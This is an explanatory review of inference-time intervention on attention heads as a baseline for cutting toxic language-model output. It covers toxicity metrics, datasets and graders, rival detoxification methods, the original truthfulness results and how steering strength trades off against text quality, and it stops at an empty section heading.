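# Inference-time intervention on attention heads as a baseline for reducing toxic text

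## How toxic output is measured and what a baseline has to show

Large language models continue the text they are given. Much of their training data comes from the web, so some of what they write is insulting, hateful or threatening. Researchers call such output toxic and have tried many ways to reduce it. One of the simplest is inference-time intervention (ITI), which adds a fixed vector of numbers to the outputs of selected attention heads, small components of the network, at every token the model generates. ITI was published in 2023 as a way to make answers more truthful. It has since become a standard baseline, or comparison method, in papers that propose new ways to reduce toxicity.

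Results for ITI range from a 5% cut in a toxicity score to a more than fivefold drop in toxic outputs. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing where in the network the vector was added, which prompts the model continued, which classifier scored the text and how much the quality of the writing suffered.

### Inside the model

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of transformer layers. *Self-Detoxifying Language Models via Toxification Reversal* (Leong, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) describes this process as a stream of information. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer computes something from it and adds the result back.

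A layer does this in two steps. First, its attention block carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. Several attention heads work in parallel within the block, and each has its own learned weights that determine which earlier tokens matter and what to copy from them. Then the MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron, a small conventional neural network) transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the current token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, draws one, appends it and repeats the process.

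For layer ℓ with H heads, the attention block adds this to the stream:

$$a^{\ell} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} v^{\ell,h}\, W_O^{\ell,h}$$

Here v is the output of head h, and W_O is the matrix that maps this output back into the stream. An intervention can change a single v, which is one small term in the sum, or the whole of a, so where it is applied matters. The methods that papers call ITI differ in where they intervene. GPT-2 large, an older model that many toxicity papers use, has 36 layers of 20 heads each, which gives 720 heads to choose from.

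A component's activation is the vector it outputs for one token. To test whether activations contain information about toxicity, researchers collect them from toxic and harmless sentences and train a linear probe, which is a classifier of the form p = σ(w·x + b). Here x is the activation, w is a learned weight vector, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. If the probe classifies new sentences correctly, the activations contain information about toxicity, and w gives a direction in which toxic and harmless activations differ. A simpler method subtracts the average activation on undesired text from the average on desired text, which gives the mean-difference direction.

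Both recipes find directions that correlate with toxicity. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, object that such directions may predict toxicity without causing it. For example, a head's activations could differ reliably between prompts with and without swearwords even if the head has no effect on which word the model chooses next.

### What counts as toxic

Most of the field took its definition of toxicity from Perspective API, a free web service that scores text between 0 and 1. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, runs the service and defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably make others leave the conversation.

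*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the service and finds problems with this definition. Toxic posts do not reliably drive people away. In one experiment, removing them from social media feeds made users spend less time there. The public definition also requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, while the instructions for the people who labelled the training data let them call a comment toxic for either reason alone. In practice, "toxic" in a results table means that a particular classifier gave the text a high score.

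### The prompts and sentences

The usual test is RealToxicityPrompts (RTP). Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) took 100,000 sentences from English web text, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's toxicity scale, and cut each sentence in half. The first half is the prompt, and the model writes the rest. About 22,000 of the prompts are themselves toxic.

Many later papers use only a hard subset. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026), for instance, tests on about 1,199 prompts. Gehman and colleagues had already found 1,225 prompts that drew at least one extremely toxic continuation from every unmodified model they tried. Models produce far more toxic text on prompts like these before any intervention, so a percentage reduction on them does not imply the same percentage reduction on the full set.

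Half-sentences suit base models, which are trained only to continue text, but instruction-tuned models, which are also trained to follow requests, need prompts closer to a conversation. *Realistic Evaluation of Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Luong, Le and colleagues, 2024) built such a set, Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity (TET), from more than a million real conversations with 25 models. A hate-speech classifier flagged the answers to 6,571 prompts. Those prompts were then run through five open models, and TET kept the 2,546 that drew the most toxic answers according to Perspective. The high toxicity of those five models on TET is therefore partly a result of how the prompts were selected. But ChatGPT 3.5, which was not among the five, also averaged 24.4 on a 100-point scale, compared with 5.3 on another set of similarly toxic prompts.

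That comparison set came from *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022), a dataset of 274,186 statements that GPT-3 generated about 13 minority groups. Half are toxic and half benign. About 98% contain no slurs or swearwords, so the dataset covers prejudice expressed without bad language.

The Implicit Hate corpus contains similar text written by people. For *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) collected tweets from the accounts of US hate groups, removed the openly offensive ones and had three people label each of the rest. At least two agreed on 95.3% of the tweets, but all three agreed on only 45.6%, so even human labels are uncertain for this kind of text.

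For *ParaDetox*, Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022) paid crowd workers to rewrite toxic sentences without the offence, and obtained neutral versions of 12,610 of them. Each toxic sentence shares its content with its neutral version, so the difference between their activations should mostly reflect toxicity, which makes the pairs useful for finding a steering direction.

The datasets differ widely in how far their toxicity scores can fall. *CausalDetox* (2026) lists average toxicity scores of 0.89 for its ParaDetox sentences, 0.41 for Implicit Hate and 0.33 for ToxiGen.

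### The graders

Perspective is one of four common graders. The second, Detoxify, is an open-source library from Unitary. Its model card, *unbiased toxic roberta*, lists separate outputs for toxicity, threats, insults, identity attacks and a few other categories. The third is a classifier built on the language model RoBERTa and distributed under the name s-nlp. Logacheva and colleagues trained it on about a million comments and measured an F1 score of 0.76, where 1 would mean no missed cases and no false alarms. They also used it to pick the sentences for ParaDetox, so those sentences necessarily score near the top of its scale.

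Detoxify and the s-nlp classifier were both trained on comment datasets that Jigsaw, the developer of Perspective, released for public competitions. Their agreement with Perspective is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems.

The fourth option is to use a language model as a judge. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) had a 32-billion-parameter model rate each text 0, 1 or 2, and compared its toxicity ratings with their own on 200 texts. The ratings matched on 172 texts and differed by one point on the other 28. This is good agreement, though the human raters were the researchers themselves.

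### Why a score and a rate can disagree

A toxicity score is the average of a classifier's outputs. A toxicity rate is the share of texts that the classifier labels toxic, usually those at 0.5 or above. The difference sounds minor, but it can decide which method wins. Take four continuations and two invented methods:

| | Scores of the four texts | Average score | Rate at 0.5 | Rate at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
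| No intervention | 0.95, 0.55, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.425 | 50% | 25% |
| Method A | 0.95, 0.45, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.400 | 25% | 25% |
| Method B | 0.55, 0.55, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.300 | 50% | 0% |

Method A halves the toxicity rate at a threshold of 0.5 by slightly lowering the score of one borderline text, but it reduces the average score by only 6%. Method B reduces the average by 29% without changing that rate. At a threshold of 0.7, Method B has the lower rate. Hartmann and colleagues report that researchers often choose thresholds ad hoc, including 0.7, and often don't state them in their papers.

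The threshold is also arbitrary. Gehman and colleagues treated Perspective's output as a probability because Jigsaw had calibrated it. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw calibrated it on a dataset that was half toxic, unlike any real collection of text.

Papers that use RTP often report two harsher measures, both based on 25 continuations per prompt. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's continuations, averaged across prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. For GPT-2 small, Gehman and colleagues found a toxicity probability of 48% on non-toxic prompts and 88% on toxic ones.

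These numbers look alarming partly because each prompt gets 25 attempts. If every continuation had the same independent chance p of being toxic, the toxicity probability would be 1 − (1 − p)^25, and a p of only 2.6% would produce the 48%. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, drew one continuation per prompt from the same model and found 4.2% of them toxic. Using 25 attempts can also make improvements look smaller. Under the same formula, a method that halved p would lower a toxicity probability of 88% only to about 65%.

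### What the classifiers get wrong

When Gehman and colleagues checked Perspective against their own judgement, they agreed with it on 88% of 100 human-written documents but only 80% of 100 texts from GPT-2. Many of the errors are systematic, so unlike random errors, they still matter over thousands of texts.

In Jigsaw's own early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. In 2021 Xu and colleagues found that classifiers flag African-American English too often, so filtering with them removes the speech of minorities. Welbl and colleagues reported in the same year that detoxified models became worse at modelling text by and about marginalised groups. They also found that human raters often disagreed with the high toxicity scores that remained after strong detoxification.

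Newer evidence supports this. Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which Perspective flags reclaimed slurs and LGBTQ content too readily and misses implicit hate. One abusive word scored 0.10 in Hindi, while the same insult scored 0.97 in English. In tests by Hartvigsen and colleagues, classifiers wrongly flagged the harmless statement "child abuse is wrong, racism is wrong, sexism is wrong" and rated as neutral a claim that a minority group had been bred for sports and entertainment.

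Both kinds of error can make a detoxification method look more effective than it is. An intervention would lower a model's toxicity score if it merely stopped the model from mentioning gay people, or if it replaced slurs with politely worded prejudice.

### The end of Perspective

Jigsaw also updated Perspective over the years, sometimes without announcing it. Hartmann and colleagues cite a rescoring of RTP with a later version, in which about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. The number of toxic prompts fell by 49%, although the text had not changed. The same rescoring changed the ranking of 37 models on HELM, a large benchmark suite. Anyone who compared a new result with an old published one could have mistaken Jigsaw's update for a better method.

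Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as its last day, with no new access requests after February 2026 and no direct help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million existing texts from 77 datasets, but these don't cover text that models generate after the shutdown. From January 2027, researchers will be unable to add a new method to an old table of Perspective scores, or to check its existing rows by generating new text.

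Comparisons within one paper remain usable because a single version of the grader scored everything. *TriEval* (2026) replaces Perspective with a language-model judge because an external service can change between versions. A judge improves on this only if the researchers keep the model fixed and publish its instructions.

### Checking that the text is still good

A model that outputs nothing but "the the the" is never toxic. Papers therefore report a guardrail measure beside toxicity, most often perplexity, which expresses how improbable a text is to a language model. For a text of N tokens it is

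$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to pick among ten equally likely tokens.

Researchers use perplexity in two ways. Singh and colleagues run the altered model over fixed text, a collection of Wikipedia articles. If perplexity rises, the intervention has damaged the model's predictions on ordinary prose. Leong and colleagues take text that the altered model generated and compute its perplexity with a larger, separate model. This is meant to measure fluency, though repetitive text can get a deceptively low perplexity. The two values are not interchangeable, and researchers who report only the fixed-text version have not checked what their model writes.

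The other common guardrail is accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. MMLU measures whether the model can still pick out correct facts. Macocco and colleagues point out that this ability has little to do with whether the model's free-form writing has deteriorated.

### The rivals

Prompting puts an instruction, such as a request to be polite, in front of the user's text without changing the model. Self-debiasing, a more elaborate method that Schick and colleagues proposed in 2021, runs the model a second time with a prefix that invites toxic text, then lowers the probability of the words that this prefix makes more likely. Prompting takes few resources, but Singh and colleagues note that it offers limited protection against users who write prompts designed to defeat it.

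Fine-tuning changes the model's weights through further training. Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on non-toxic web documents, which lowered its toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 48% to 23%. Newer versions train only small added matrices, a technique called LoRA. Fine-tuning requires extra computation up front but almost none afterwards.

Decoding with auxiliary models changes the probabilities of the next token. The best-known example is DExperts, from 2021, which runs two extra models beside the main one: an "expert" that its developers fine-tuned on non-toxic comments and an "anti-expert" that they fine-tuned on toxic ones. At each step it computes

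$$P(x_t) \propto P_{\text{base}}(x_t)\left(\frac{P_{\text{expert}}(x_t)}{P_{\text{anti}}(x_t)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

so that a token gains probability when the expert favours it more than the anti-expert does. The exponent α sets the strength. In the tests by Leong and colleagues on non-toxic prompts, DExperts cut the toxicity probability of GPT-2 large from 38.2% to 10.0%, a fall of 74%, while expected maximum toxicity fell by only 36%. It needed three times the parameters.

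Surana and colleagues replicated DExperts on GPT-2 small, and toxic continuations on RTP fell from 4.2% to zero. On ToxiGen prompts, 1.5% of continuations were toxic, which they interpret as a weakness against implicit hate. The evidence for that is thin because they did not run the unmodified model on ToxiGen, so we can't tell how much DExperts helped there. They also did not measure fluency.

Generation time rose from 0.2 to 2.0 seconds on RTP and to 3.2 seconds on ToxiGen. Longer outputs probably explain most of the difference between the two datasets, since DExperts does the same computation for every token and the ToxiGen runs allowed 30 new tokens instead of 20. Surana and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of the ToxiGen prompts.

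DExperts also illustrates the grading problem. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective's scores shaped its training labels, and Perspective then graded its output. Leong and colleagues used a different classifier and noticed that it misclassified DExperts' toxic texts as harmless more often than those of other methods. Automatic measures had put DExperts ahead of their own method, but human raters judged their method's texts less toxic in 18.8% of comparisons and DExperts' in 9.4%, with ties in the rest. The comparison used only 50 samples and agreement among the raters was only fair, so it suggests but does not establish that the automatic measures favored DExperts.

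Activation steering, the family of methods that includes ITI, changes activations during generation and leaves the weights as they are. The researcher finds a direction, for example with a linear probe or a mean difference, and a multiplier called the strength sets how far to move the activations along it. Adding a vector takes very little compute. PPLM, an early related method that recomputed activations with the help of a toxicity classifier, took 14 seconds per generation in tests by Gehman and colleagues, compared with 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2.

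### What makes a baseline fair

A new method can look good because its baseline is weak, so the baseline should get the same advantages, including a similar amount of data. Macocco and colleagues used 356 toxic and 379 non-toxic texts for their steering methods, and 455 examples of a toxic prompt followed by a harmless continuation for fine-tuning. The fine-tuning examples are different because they have to show the desired behaviour after a toxic prompt, but the amounts are close enough for a reasonable comparison.

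Equal tuning is harder to verify. Every method here has a strength setting, and ITI also requires a choice of heads or layers. Researchers tend to spend more effort tuning their own method than someone else's. Even careful researchers can get a baseline's settings wrong. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (2026) lists α = 0.0 among its settings for DExperts in a sentiment test. With α at zero, the expert and the anti-expert drop out of the formula, so if the experiment really ran with that value, the baseline was plain GPT-2.

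The sampling also has to match. Gehman and colleagues drew 10 continuations per prompt for PPLM, which is slow, and 25 for everything else. Fewer continuations mean fewer chances of a toxic one, so part of PPLM's low toxicity probability (17% on non-toxic prompts) came from the smaller sample.

Finally, methods need to be compared at the same loss of text quality, since almost any of them can reach low toxicity if the text is allowed to degrade enough. Leong and colleagues report results for self-debiasing on non-toxic prompts. Its weakest setting lowered toxicity probability from 38.2% to 32.3%, with a perplexity of 13.2, and its strongest lowered it to 20.3%, with a perplexity of 21.1. Their own method reached 17.5% at a perplexity of 13.1. Its lead is about three percentage points over the strongest setting but almost fifteen over the weakest, which has nearly the same perplexity. A single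 row in a table hides this difference. A trade-off curve shows it by plotting toxicity against lost quality as each method's strength varies, and the best edge of such a curve (the Pareto front) gives the lowest toxicity available at each level of quality.

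## The original method: shifting heads to make answers truthful

Inference-time intervention was first developed to make a language model answer questions more truthfully. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) worked mainly with LLaMA-7B, an open base model from Meta, and TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as what happens if you walk under a ladder. LLaMA-7B answered fewer than a third of the questions truthfully, but a linear probe on the output of a single attention head distinguished true answers from false ones with 83% accuracy.

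Li and colleagues concluded that the model contains information about truth that does not reach its output. The comparison somewhat favors the probe, which only has to judge an answer someone else wrote and would be right half the time by guessing, while the model has to produce an answer itself. But the gap suggested an experiment. If some heads behave differently on true and false answers, pushing their outputs toward the "true" side might change what the model writes. Li and colleagues presented the results as a spotlight paper at NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine-learning conference.

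### From labelled answers to a shift

TruthfulQA has an average of 3.2 true and 4.1 false reference answers per question. Li and colleagues paired each answer with its question to get 5,918 labelled examples. They ran LLaMA-7B on every example and recorded the output of each head at the last token, where a head can draw on the whole question and answer. The model has 32 layers of 32 heads, so each example yields 1,024 vectors of 128 numbers.

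They then trained a separate probe for each head on four fifths of the examples and measured its accuracy on the remaining fifth. Many heads were close to 50%, which is no better than guessing. The best, the 18th head in the 14th layer, reached 83.3%. Li and colleagues ranked all heads by this accuracy and kept the top K. They chose K = 48, less than 5% of the total.

The method uses a direction and a scale for each selected head. The direction θ, which the paper calls "mass mean shift", points from the mean activation for false answers to the mean for true ones and is normalized to length 1. The scale σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations projected onto θ. Some heads' outputs vary much more than others', so multiplying by σ allows the same strength α to be used for all of them.

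ITI adds the vector α·σ·θ to the output of each selected head each time the model generates a token. The vector is the same for every prompt and position. In this standard version, the probes choose the heads but not the direction of the shift. Li and colleagues also tested a variant that uses the probe's weights as the direction.

### Why the shift fits into a bias

In the notation introduced earlier, head h of layer ℓ outputs a vector v, and the matrix W_O maps it into the residual stream. With ITI, the attention block adds

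$$a^{\ell}_{\text{ITI}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \left(v^{\ell,h} + \alpha\,\sigma^{\ell,h}\,\theta^{\ell,h}\right) W_O^{\ell,h}$$

where θ is zero for every head outside the top K. Multiplying out the bracket separates the original output from the intervention:

$$a^{\ell}_{\text{ITI}} = a^{\ell} + b^{\ell}, \qquad b^{\ell} = \alpha \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sigma^{\ell,h}\,\theta^{\ell,h}\, W_O^{\ell,h}$$

For each layer, b is a single constant vector that does not depend on the text, however many heads the researcher has selected. It therefore acts as a bias term, which can be computed once and stored in the model's weights. The model then runs as usual, with almost no extra computation. Some models are available with the shift already stored, such as jujipotle's *honest_llama_7B*, a LLaMA-7B with the shift for 48 heads at α = 15.

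The stored version differs slightly from the original. Its bias applies to every token, including those of the prompt, while the original ITI starts with the answer. Later layers attend to the prompt's tokens, so shifting those tokens changes what the model works with before it starts the answer. According to the notes in the ITI code repository, *honest_llama* by likenneth, results from the two versions are not exactly comparable, and the bias should be switched on only after the prompt.

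The algebra also shows that intervening on heads is a special case of adding a vector to a layer's whole attention output, so adding the right vector would reproduce ITI exactly. The head-level method is distinguished by how it builds that vector, using only the few heads that pass a test.

### A toxicity example in two dimensions

Suppose that a head's output has two numbers instead of 128. Its average on toxic sentences is (1, 0) and its average on non-toxic sentences is (0, 1). Subtracting the toxic mean from the non-toxic one gives (−1, 1), which has a length of 1.41, so the unit direction is θ = (−0.707, 0.707). Let σ be 0.5. ITI then moves every activation by 0.5α along θ:

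| Strength α | Length of the shift | Toxic mean moves to | Non-toxic mean moves to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | (0.65, 0.35) | (−0.35, 1.35) |
| 2.83 | 1.41 | (0, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| 5 | 2.5 | (−0.77, 1.77) | (−1.77, 2.77) |
| 15 | 7.5 | (−4.30, 5.30) | (−5.30, 6.30) |

At α = 2.83, the toxic mean equals the non-toxic mean, and at α = 5 it overshoots by 1.09. ITI adds its vector whether or not the text is about to turn toxic, so it also pushes harmless activations out of their usual range, as the last column shows.

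Li and colleagues chose α = 15, which looks extreme here and was extreme in their experiment too. They computed σ over true and false answers together, so the distance between the two means is itself part of the spread. If D is that distance, π the share of examples in one class and s² the variance within the classes, then

$$\sigma^2 = s^2 + \pi(1-\pi)D^2$$

With two classes of equal size, D can therefore never exceed 2σ. (The gap of 2.83σ in the example is possible only if the smaller class makes up less than about a seventh of the data.) TruthfulQA's classes are nearly equal, so a strength of 15 moved the activations more than seven times the distance between the means. ITI therefore pushes "false" activations far beyond those typical of either class.

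Surprisingly, the model still writes sentences after its heads are shifted. Li and colleagues tested its tolerance by shifting the selected heads by 20 standard deviations in random directions, and the model's behaviour barely changed. They suggest that disturbing individual heads has little effect on fluency or knowledge, while pushing many heads in a meaningful direction adds up to a change in behaviour.

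Strengths are not comparable between papers that define the shift differently. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) multiplies α by the full mean difference, without σ and without scaling the vector to length 1. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) multiplies a unit vector by the length of the activation being changed. In the example above, a strength of 1 would move the toxic mean by 0.5 in ITI, by 1.41 under the first paper's definition, and by 1 under the second's.

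### The results on TruthfulQA

A model can avoid every falsehood by answering "I have no comment". TruthfulQA therefore scores answers for both truth and informativeness, and its main metric is the product of the two. Two fine-tuned GPT-3 models grade the answers. Li and colleagues checked these grades against human judgement and found that the models slightly overestimated truthfulness and underestimated informativeness.

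The best-known result is for Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions. ITI doubled its score on the combined metric from 32.5% to 65.1%, though the paper's abstract calls this figure truthfulness.

| Model and method | True × informative | True | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5% | 31.6% | 2.16 |
| LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned | 36.1% | 47.1% | 2.10 |
| LLaMA-7B with ITI | 43.5% | 49.1% | 2.48 |
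| LLaMA-7B, few-shot prompting | 49.5% | 49.5% | not reported |
| LLaMA-7B, few-shot prompting and ITI | 51.4% | 53.5% | not reported |
| Alpaca | 32.5% | 32.7% | 2.56 |
| Alpaca with ITI | 65.1% | 66.6% | 2.92 |
| Vicuna | 51.5% | 55.6% | 2.63 |
| Vicuna with ITI | 74.0% | 88.6% | 3.36 |

In the original paper, few-shot prompting, which puts sample questions with true answers before the real question, beat ITI on LLaMA-7B by six points. Li and colleagues intended to give every method in this comparison 5% of the questions to learn from, but their appendix mentions 10% for prompting, which would have favoured it. Adding ITI to the prompt gained only another 1.9 points, compared with 13 points for ITI alone, so the two seem to produce much of the same improvement.

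ITI needed very little data. Five percent of TruthfulQA is about 41 questions, and the score levelled off early as Li and colleagues added more. They chose K and α by testing a range of values on 81 questions.

The cross-entropy column shows that ITI made the models worse at predicting ordinary web text. Cross-entropy is the logarithm of perplexity, so LLaMA-7B's increase from 2.16 to 2.48 means that its perplexity rose from about 8.7 to 11.9, or 38%. Alpaca's rose by 43%. Vicuna, another instruction-tuned relative of LLaMA, gave true answers 88.6% of the time with ITI, but its perplexity on web text more than doubled.

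ITI also made answers less informative. Dividing the combined score by the truth score gives about 97% informative answers for plain LLaMA-7B and 89% with ITI. For Vicuna, the figure fell from 93% to 84%. Part of the gain in truthfulness therefore came from more noncommittal answers.

Li and colleagues printed the model's answers before and after the intervention. Asked about walking under a ladder, the unmodified model predicted bad luck, and the steered model answered that nothing happens. Of the answers to 22 questions about superstitions, eight changed from false to true and none changed from true to false. Results were worse on 17 questions about the weather, where five answers became true, one became false and ten stayed false. Asked where it never stops raining, the unmodified model answered the rain forest and the steered model answered the desert. Steering can make a model less likely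 to repeat folk wisdom, but it cannot supply a fact that the model lacks.

### Which heads and which direction

Li and colleagues also varied the parts of the method one at a time. They used half of the questions to find heads and directions and the other half to score them, then swapped the halves. Each row uses the strength that worked best for it.

| Heads and direction (LLaMA-7B) | α | True × informative | Cross-entropy |
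|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | – | 30.5% | 2.16 |
| Selected heads, random direction | 20 | 31.2% | 2.19 |
| Selected heads, CCS direction | 5 | 33.4% | 2.21 |
| Selected heads, probe direction | 15 | 34.8% | 2.21 |
| Selected heads, mean difference | 20 | 42.3% | 2.41 |
| All heads, mean difference | 5 | 35.4% | 2.19 |
| Selected single numbers, mean difference | 15 | 39.2% | 4.01 |

The random direction rules out the possibility that any large disturbance makes the model more truthful. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found the same in a newer experiment, which learned directions from 200 questions and tested them on 617 others. The strongest negative and strongest positive pushes along a learned direction gave results 9.1 percentage points apart. The difference was below one point for a random direction and for one at right angles to the learned direction.

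CCS (contrast-consistent search), which finds a direction from pairs of opposing answers without labels, did little better than chance. For the last row, Li and colleagues used a single probe over the outputs of all heads together to pick individual numbers instead of whole heads. This raised the share of true answers to 55.3%, the highest in the table's experiments, but made the model's predictions on ordinary text far worse.

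Steering all heads gave 35.4%, against 42.3% for the selected ones. Steering all of them damages the model at a lower strength, so the best strength was only 5. This supports selecting heads, but the evidence is weaker than a seven-point lead suggests. Li and colleagues describe their results as stable across random seeds, yet they list a standard deviation of 0.0495 for ITI over five runs, which is almost certainly a proportion and therefore about five percentage points.

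The difference in results between the probe direction and the mean difference is more puzzling. The probe's weights give the direction that best separates true from false, yet shifting heads along it gained only 4.3 points, compared with 11.8 for the mean difference.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose that the variance of the activations within each class is nine times larger along the first axis than along the second. A classifier should then rely mostly on the second axis, which is less noisy. Its ideal direction is (−1, 9), or (−0.11, 0.99) at length 1. A step of 1.41 along it moves the toxic mean from (1, 0) to (0.84, 1.41), which changes the second number a lot and the first very little. If later layers respond to the first number, the probe direction steers badly even though it classifies well. The mean difference changes both numbers by the amount that separates the classes.

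Sadeghi and Becker tested this on three current instruction-tuned models. They built a whole family of directions between the two extremes:

$$w_{\lambda} \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

Here Δμ is the mean difference, Σ_W is the within-class covariance, and λ sets how much to ignore that covariance (it is not a steering strength). A small λ gives a direction like a probe's, and a very large λ gives the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker measured how well each direction classified and how strongly it steered. They adjusted the steering strength so that every direction disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. Li and colleagues did not control for this, and their mean-difference run disturbed the model more than their probe run did.

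In Sadeghi and Becker's tests, the best classifying direction was never the best steering direction. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe direction had only 21–64% of the effect of steering with the mean difference. For sentiment, the two worked about equally well, and a direction between them did 27–56% better, though that advantage shrank or vanished when the texts used to find the direction matched those used for steering. Sadeghi and Becker changed the residual stream of whole layers instead of single heads, and they did not test toxicity. A baseline built on a probe direction is much weaker than the original method if toxicity behaves like truthfulness, but the choice matters less if it behaves like sentiment. This is relevant to many of the published toxicity results, because ITI-c, the variant in Apple's comparisons, takes its shift from a linear classifier.

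### Too little, too much

As Li and colleagues increased α, the combined score rose and then fell. The model replied "I have no comment" to more and more questions, which kept its answers true but made them useless. The researchers had no theory for choosing the best α and recommended trial and error, with a higher value for users who worry most about false answers.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues have since supplied part of a theory. They analysed a simplified language model that has learned its training data perfectly and steered it along a mean difference. For small strengths, the increase in cross-entropy is

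$$\Delta \mathrm{CE}(\alpha) \approx c\,\alpha^2, \qquad c \ge 0$$

The formula has no term proportional to α because a model that already predicts its data as well as possible can't improve with a small push in either direction. The damage is negligible at first but accelerates, with each doubling of a small α quadrupling the damage. As α increases, most words associated with the target concept gain probability, then lose it as a handful of words come to dominate.

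Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that in transformers, a large enough shift makes the model's next-word probabilities the same whatever the user wrote. They found the predicted patterns in eleven real models, with some exceptions where punctuation dominated the output. This matters for toxicity tests because text unrelated to the prompt can still get an excellent score.

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports tests of strengths from 1 to 20 on a range of personality traits. The traits were most pronounced at low to moderate strengths and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. A toxicity baseline run at a single strength, without a similar search, could use a strength below or above the one with the largest effect.

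### What one vector cannot do

Some of the method's limits were visible in the original data. When Li and colleagues plotted the activations of their best head, those for true and false answers overlapped heavily. A constant shift moves both sets by the same amount and leaves the overlap unchanged, so the method cannot correct the false answers without also disturbing the true ones.

They also trained a second probe on the same head, with its direction held at right angles to the first, and this probe still did better than chance. Information about truth is therefore spread over several directions even within one head, and ITI pushes along only one of them.

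The shift carried over only partly to other datasets. Without new tuning, Li and colleagues applied the TruthfulQA directions to two sets of general-knowledge questions, where the model had to prefer the right answer to a plausible false one written by GPT-4. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions and from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA. On MMLU it rose from 35.7% to 40.2%, which they attribute to the similar question format.

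That last gain did not reappear on a newer model. In *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention*, Hoscilowicz, Wiacek and colleagues (2024) applied standard ITI to LLaMA-2-7B, and its MMLU score went from 38.5% to 38.6%. Accuracy fell by about a point on ARC, a set of school science questions, and rose by three points on OpenBookQA. Even on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, the benchmark ITI was developed on, accuracy only rose from 33.5% to 36.4%.

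Their own version reached 50.2% accuracy. It uses a small neural network as the probe and averages activations over the last several tokens instead of using only the final one. Removing either change lowered accuracy to between 40% and 43%, so standard ITI evidently misses some usable information.

### Aiming the method at toxicity

The algorithm is not specific to truth. To use it against toxicity, a researcher replaces the true and false answers with non-toxic and toxic sentences, trains new probes, selects new heads and computes new directions. *CausalDetox* describes the standard method this way, with the direction running from the mean toxic activation to the mean non-toxic one. Hoscilowicz and colleagues point out that every new concept needs its own labelled data and probes.

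Applying the method to toxicity involves other, less obvious changes. The final token is a natural place to judge whether an answer is true, because the claim is complete by then. But an insult can come anywhere in a sentence, and the last token may carry only a weak trace of it. TruthfulQA answers are also short, and the model always picks its most probable next token, whereas toxicity tests usually sample many continuations, so a strong shift has more chances to disrupt the text.

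A model that dodges every question scores zero on TruthfulQA's combined metric. A toxicity score has no such safeguard, so a separate measure, such as perplexity, must provide one.

Researchers can use an existing implementation of ITI in AISteer360, an open-source toolkit from IBM Research described in *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026). One part of the code trains the probes and computes the directions, another picks the top K heads, and a third adds the shift. Users can steer all tokens, only those after the prompt, or only the last few. The accompanying tutorial, IBM's *Inference-Time Intervention (ITI)*, lists toxic and non-toxic text as another possible use, provided a linear probe can separate the two in at least some heads.

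The tutorial reruns the method on LLaMA-7B and reports that multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 27.5% to 34.0%. The code computes the directions from 797 of the 817 questions and then tests on all 817, so this is a demonstration and not a fair test. Even with this overlap, some categories got worse. Correct answers about superstitions rose from 6 to 16 out of 22, but correct answers to questions that confuse places fell from 7 to 1 out of 15.

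The rerun also shows that the data only loosely determine which heads are chosen. Its best head is in a different layer from the one Li and colleagues found in the same model, and the heads ranked second to tenth have probe accuracies within one percentage point of each other. With margins this small, a slightly different sample could change which heads make the top 48. *CausalDetox* selects heads by a causal criterion instead of probe accuracy.

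IBM lists K = 48 and α = 15 as the paper's defaults for LLaMA-7B. Li and colleagues tuned both numbers for truthfulness on that one model. In GPT-2 large, which has 720 heads, 48 would be a noticeably larger share, and the original experiments don't show what strength would suit toxicity in that model.

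## The Activation Transport comparison: large reductions that depend on the layer

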